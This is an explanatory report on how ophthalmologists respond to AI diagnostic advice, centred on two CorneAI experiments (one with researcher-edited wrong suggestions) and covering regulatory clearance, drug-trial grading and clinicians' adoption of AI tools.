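Manufacturers could set a separate limit for each instrument, which would correct an average difference like the one between the Keratograph and the IDRA, but not the scatter in individual results. For the first break, the limits of agreement between those two instruments ran from 8 seconds shorter on the Keratograph to 15 seconds longer. A clinic can reduce its own part of the scatter by averaging several readings, keeping the room and the blinking instructions the same, and using the same instrument at every visit.

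## Clinicians reading slit-lamp images with AI advice

Some software only suggests a diagnosis and leaves the decision to the clinician, so its effect on consistency depends on how clinicians respond to its suggestions, including wrong ones. Two Japanese experiments tested this with a program called CorneAI.

CorneAI sorts photographs of the front of the eye into nine categories: normal eyes, infectious keratitis (inflammation of the cornea caused by infection), immunological keratitis (the same inflammation caused by the immune system), scars, deposits in the cornea, bullous keratopathy (a swollen, blistered cornea), surface tumours, a clouded lens, and acute angle-closure glaucoma (a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye). The developers trained the program on 5,270 slit-lamp photographs from 18 institutions. For each new photograph, it shows an estimated likelihood for each category.

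CorneAI does not grade staining. *Analysis of the performance of the CorneAI for iOS*, which tested the phone version, excluded photographs taken with fluorescein. The two experiments are therefore evidence of how doctors respond to advice, and are only indirectly relevant to dry eye.

### Forty ophthalmologists with and without advice

Maehara, Ueno and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence support improves diagnosis accuracy in anterior segment eye diseases*, asked 20 specialists and 20 residents to classify 100 images of 50 eyes, each photographed once with a slit lamp and once with an iPhone. The doctors first worked alone and were not told which of their answers were right. Two to four weeks later, they classified the same images in a different order, this time with CorneAI's answers.

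| Group | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 82.8% | 90.0% |
| Residents | 75.6% | 86.2% |
| All 40 doctors | 79.2% | 88.8% |

CorneAI alone was right 86% of the time. The doctors would have scored the same if they had always followed it, so they must have overruled some of its mistakes to reach the published overall figure of 88.8%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the averages for the two equal-sized groups imply 88.1%.

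The doctors' scores also became more alike. The standard deviation of their scores fell from 7.9 to 5.3 percentage points, and the gap between specialists and residents fell from 7.2 points to 3.8. A patient's chance of a correct diagnosis therefore depended less on which doctor read the image.

Higher accuracy alone could account for this narrowing. The average error rate fell from 20.8% to 11.2%. If every doctor's error rate had fallen in the same proportion, the standard deviation would have dropped to about 4.3 points, lower than the 5.3 the researchers found. So the advice reduced everyone's errors but did not especially help the weakest readers catch up.

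### Why similar scores do not measure agreement

Two doctors who each classify 80 of 100 images correctly are both right on 80 images if they misclassify the same 20, but on only 60 if their mistakes don't overlap.

The average scores set a minimum for how often doctors agreed. Without AI, on average, two doctors must both have been right on at least 58% of the images (2 × 79.2% − 100%). With AI, the minimum was 78%. Agreement therefore likely improved, but the true figures could have been well above both minimums, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing the doctors' answers image by image, for example with kappa, and the researchers did not report doing so.

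### Where CorneAI's own mistakes fell

CorneAI misclassified 14 of the 100 images. Seven of these showed immunological keratitis or acute angle-closure glaucoma, although only 18 of the 100 images showed either condition.

CorneAI was also wrong more often on images that the doctors found difficult. On 26 images, fewer than 70% of the doctors had been right without help. CorneAI's suggestion was correct for 19 of these, and the doctors' accuracy improved significantly on all 19. Its suggestion was wrong for the other seven, and accuracy on those did not improve. CorneAI was therefore wrong on 27% of the difficult images, compared with 9% of the rest.

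The likelihood that CorneAI displayed with a diagnosis was a poor guide to whether the diagnosis was correct. Maehara and colleagues list six images for which it offered more than one possible diagnosis. The highest likelihood among its first choices was 0.723, for a case of immunological keratitis that it misclassified as a clouded lens. The share of doctors who classified that image correctly fell from 21.4% to 9.8%. CorneAI's first choice was correct for two of the six images, with likelihoods of only 0.505 and 0.537.

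A wrong first suggestion from CorneAI did not always make doctors less accurate. For one clouded lens, CorneAI put bullous keratopathy first and the correct answer third, and the share of correct answers rose from 14.3% to 29.3%. The lower suggestions may have reminded some doctors of a diagnosis they had not considered. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 40, so the list may include answers from doctors outside the main analysis.

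### What happened when the advice was deliberately wrong

CorneAI made too few mistakes in the first experiment to show clearly how doctors respond to them. Maehara, Ueno and colleagues therefore created some mistakes for *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis* (2025). They asked 23 ophthalmologists to classify 60 slit-lamp photographs as infectious or immunological keratitis, first alone and then with CorneAI. The distinction affects treatment because steroid drops calm an immune reaction but can make an infection worse.

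CorneAI had classified all 60 photographs correctly. The researchers edited its output to show the wrong diagnosis for 18 of them (30%), choosing ones in which the two kinds of keratitis were hard to tell apart. On the other 42, where the advice was correct, the doctors' accuracy rose from 83.3% to 92.1%. The table shows the results for the 18 photographs with wrong advice.

| Group | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong advice |
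|---|---|---|
| 7 corneal specialists | 60.3% | 53.2% |
| 7 other specialists | 58.7% | 30.2% |
| 9 residents | 53.1% | 32.7% |
| All 23 doctors | 56.3% | 38.2% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 75.2% without AI to 75.9% with it. For the average doctor, correct advice added about 3.7 right answers and wrong advice removed about 3.3. Maehara and colleagues conclude that advice from a program with about 70% accuracy does not significantly alter diagnostic performance. That is true of average accuracy, but the advice led to better diagnoses for some patients and worse ones for others.

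The other specialists' correct answers fell by nearly half on the edited photographs, so general ophthalmic training did little to protect them. The researchers conclude that corneal specialists were not misled, because their fall in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Seven people are too few to support that conclusion. Corneal specialists resisted wrong advice better than their colleagues, but probably not completely. Their accuracy fell for five of the six diseases in the experiment and rose for none, and the averages for the six diseases imply a slightly larger fall than the table does, from about 62% to 52%.

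An error rate of 30% is plausible for keratitis images. In the first experiment, CorneAI was right 86% of the time overall, but it misclassified 6 of the 22 keratitis images, or 27%. That task was harder, though, because CorneAI had nine categories to choose from.

The researchers had first tried making half of the program's answers wrong. Two of them tested this version on themselves and stopped trusting it because so many answers were clearly incorrect. Doctors' reliance on a program may therefore depend on how often they notice its mistakes. A program that is wrong only 5% of the time would mislead doctors about fewer patients, but doctors might be more likely to believe each wrong answer. The experiment used only one error rate, so it cannot show whether this happens.

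### More agreement without more accuracy

The doctors had only two diagnoses to choose from, so all those who were wrong about a photograph gave the same answer, and wrong advice could make them agree more. Without AI, residents correctly classified the edited photographs of marginal keratitis, an immune reaction near the edge of the cornea, 52% of the time, so their answers were split almost evenly between the two diagnoses. With wrong advice, only 15% of their answers were correct, and the other 85% gave the same wrong diagnosis.

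A rough calculation shows the effect across the whole experiment. If a proportion *p* of doctors classify a photograph correctly, the chance that two doctors chosen at random agree on it is:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If difficulty did not vary among the photographs with correct advice, or among those with wrong advice, two doctors would have agreed on about 66% of the 60 photographs without AI and 76% with it. But some photographs were harder than others, and if the published standard deviations describe that variation, the figures become about 77% and 83%. By either estimate, agreement rose by at least 5 percentage points, while accuracy rose by less than 1.

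A study that measured only agreement would have counted this shared error as a success. Clinicians can also share an error without AI, for example when they all count too few spots, but a program they all use can spread one error to clinicians who would otherwise have made different ones.

A second doctor who sees the same wrong AI suggestion is also less likely to catch the first doctor's mistake. Under the same simple assumption of equal difficulty, the chance that two doctors would both misdiagnose an edited photograph doubles from 19% without AI to 38% with it. Studies of AI advice therefore need to report how often doctors give the same wrong answer, as well as how often they agree.

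### Limits of the two experiments

Neither experiment had a group of doctors who classified the images a second time without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. In the first experiment, doctors saw the images again several weeks later in a new order, so they are unlikely to have remembered many, but Maehara and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Practice is unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy on the edited photographs, because it should not make doctors worse. The evidence that wrong advice does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how much correct advice helps.

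Practice could also have affected speed. Residents took 5.4 seconds per image without AI and 4.3 seconds with it, while specialists took 4.0 and 3.8 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Maehara and colleagues describe the study as the first to demonstrate a reduction in response time.

In both experiments, the researchers selected the test images from cases on which three corneal specialists had all agreed. This makes the reference standard more trustworthy but excludes the cases on which experts disagree, where more consistent diagnosis would be most useful and the program might be less reliable.

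The doctors also had much less information than they would have in a clinic, where they could ask about contact lenses, look at the eye under a different light or send a sample to a laboratory. All of these could help them reject a wrong suggestion. But a busy clinician might check the program's answer less carefully than a volunteer in an experiment. The doctors in the first experiment all worked at university hospitals, so ophthalmologists elsewhere might respond differently.

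### Regulatory clearance and drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the Pentacam Cornea OCT, a scanner that photographs the front of the eye and scans the cornea in one second (Eyes On Eyecare, 2026). Its software flags a raised risk of keratoconus, in which the cornea thins and bulges, and measures how cloudy the cornea is. Neither task involves grading staining or redness, so the clearance is not evidence about how well software grades them.

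The US rules also distinguish between visual examination and measurement. Innolitics' *MXK · Device, Analysis, Anterior Segment*, a copy of FDA data, lists instruments that analyse the front of the eye as Class II, the middle of three risk classes. The rule has a separate provision for slit lamps that are used only for visual examination and give no quantitative output. A slit lamp that calculated a staining score would not qualify for that provision.

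Manufacturers usually obtain clearance for a Class II device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They may not have to test whether different clinicians reach the same diagnosis when using it, so clearance cannot replace an experiment like those with CorneAI.

Many drug trials send their photographs to a reading centre, where a small team grades images from all the participating hospitals. A consistent error matters less in these trials than in a clinic. If a program missed a third of the stained dots in every photograph, it would underestimate staining by a third in both the treated and untreated groups, and the percentage difference between them would not change. In a clinic, the same program would miss some patients just above the five-spot limit.

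The error no longer cancels out if the treatment changes how well the program works. For example, the Düsseldorf program discards large patches of staining. If a drug healed merged patches until only separate dots remained, the program would count more dots, and the treated eyes would seem to have got worse. Before relying on a program, a reading centre could check for this by having people grade a sample of photographs from both groups without knowing who received the drug. They would have to grade the photographs before seeing the program's scores, because the second CorneAI experiment suggests that the scores could influence their grades.

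### AI advice in clinics

Many ophthalmologists are willing to use AI but do not yet do so. *Artificial Intelligence and Eye Disease*, published in August 2026, describes Tappeiner's survey of Swiss ophthalmologists and residents. More than 65% were willing to use AI for each of the diagnostic tasks in the survey, but no more than about 12% used it in practice. Only 6.6% reported that their institution had guidelines on AI, and 15.1% felt their education had prepared them adequately. For dry eye, the trade magazine Optometric Management described tools for analysing the tear film and meibomian glands as "in development" in June 2025.

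Research in working clinics is also limited. An October 2026 systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease*, found 270 original studies of AI for eye disease. Only 95 (35%) validated the AI in new clinics or regions, on prospective data or in real-world use. Retinal imaging dominated the research, and few studies compared the AI directly with clinicians.

A 2025 randomised trial of EyeFM, an AI assistant for eye doctors, is an example of stronger evidence (Wu and colleagues, discussed in the commentary *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology*, 2026). Ophthalmologists with the assistant made the correct diagnosis in 92.2% of cases, compared with 75.4% for those without it. Different doctors worked with and without the assistant, so practice on the same images cannot explain the gap. However, the trial tested screening for retinal disease, so its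 result cannot be applied to slit-lamp images. A higher rate of correct diagnoses also does not show how often doctors made the same mistake.

Another trial began in March 2026 in Hong Kong and mainland China. According to a copy of its registration on Syfrah, it aims to enrol 300 participants and compare standard practice with an AI "co-pilot" that analyses images and medical history and recommends a diagnosis and treatment. The trial will measure accuracy, treatment decisions, workflow and satisfaction. It could also measure agreement if several doctors assessed the same patients.

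Photographs taken in everyday practice may be of lower quality than those used in experiments. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Automated diagnosis of keratitis from low-quality slit-lamp images*, developed a program that repairs blurred or badly exposed photographs before classifying them. On poor-quality photographs from one hospital, it distinguished eyes with keratitis from other eyes with 91.8% accuracy, compared with 87.2% without the repair step. The improvement is useful, but nearly one in twelve answers was still wrong, and a doctor looking at the same blurred photographs may find it hard to tell which ones.

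Results from one group of hospitals may also not hold elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Application in Cornea and External Diseases*, a December 2025 review, reports accuracies of up to 99.3% for detecting infectious keratitis, but it also reports that most validation used private datasets of similar patients. If a program is less accurate in a new clinic, doctors there will receive wrong advice more often than the published figures suggest.

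### Keeping a clinician in charge

Fredrik Fineide, a doctor and researcher at Oslo Metropolitan University (OsloMet), studies how AI could help with dry eye disease. Forskning.no's *Kunstig intelligens kan gi raskere hjelp mot tørre øyne* (2026), an article OsloMet produced about this research, states that AI tools should support professionals, not replace them. In the abstract of his OsloMet thesis, Fineide warns that models can perform well during development but then struggle in real settings, and he recommends using them together with experts. Most clinicians seem to agree. In the Swiss survey, 93.9% wanted AI to assist them rather than act on its own.

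The second CorneAI experiment supports this position but also shows its weakness. Clinicians made every final decision, yet most of their answers on the edited photographs were wrong. Corneal specialists corrected the program more often than other doctors did, but residents and clinics without such specialists would probably benefit most from its advice. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Knowledge, Attitude, and Performance*, a 2025 review, found that AI improved the performance of ophthalmology residents in five of six studies, but it rated all three randomised trials as low quality.

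Fineide's work focuses on explainable AI, which shows the features behind a program's answer. This could help a doctor notice, for example, that a program had mistaken a lamp's reflection for a clouded lens. A plausible explanation could also make a wrong answer more convincing. The CorneAI experiments gave doctors likelihoods but did not test whether explanations helped them reject mistakes.

Clinics could also use CorneAI as a second reader, as Maehara and colleagues propose. If the doctor recorded a diagnosis before seeing the program's answer, any disagreement would be visible and could prompt another look, a laboratory test or a referral. In both experiments, however, the doctors could see the program's answer when they gave their second diagnosis, so the results do not show how well a true second reader would work.
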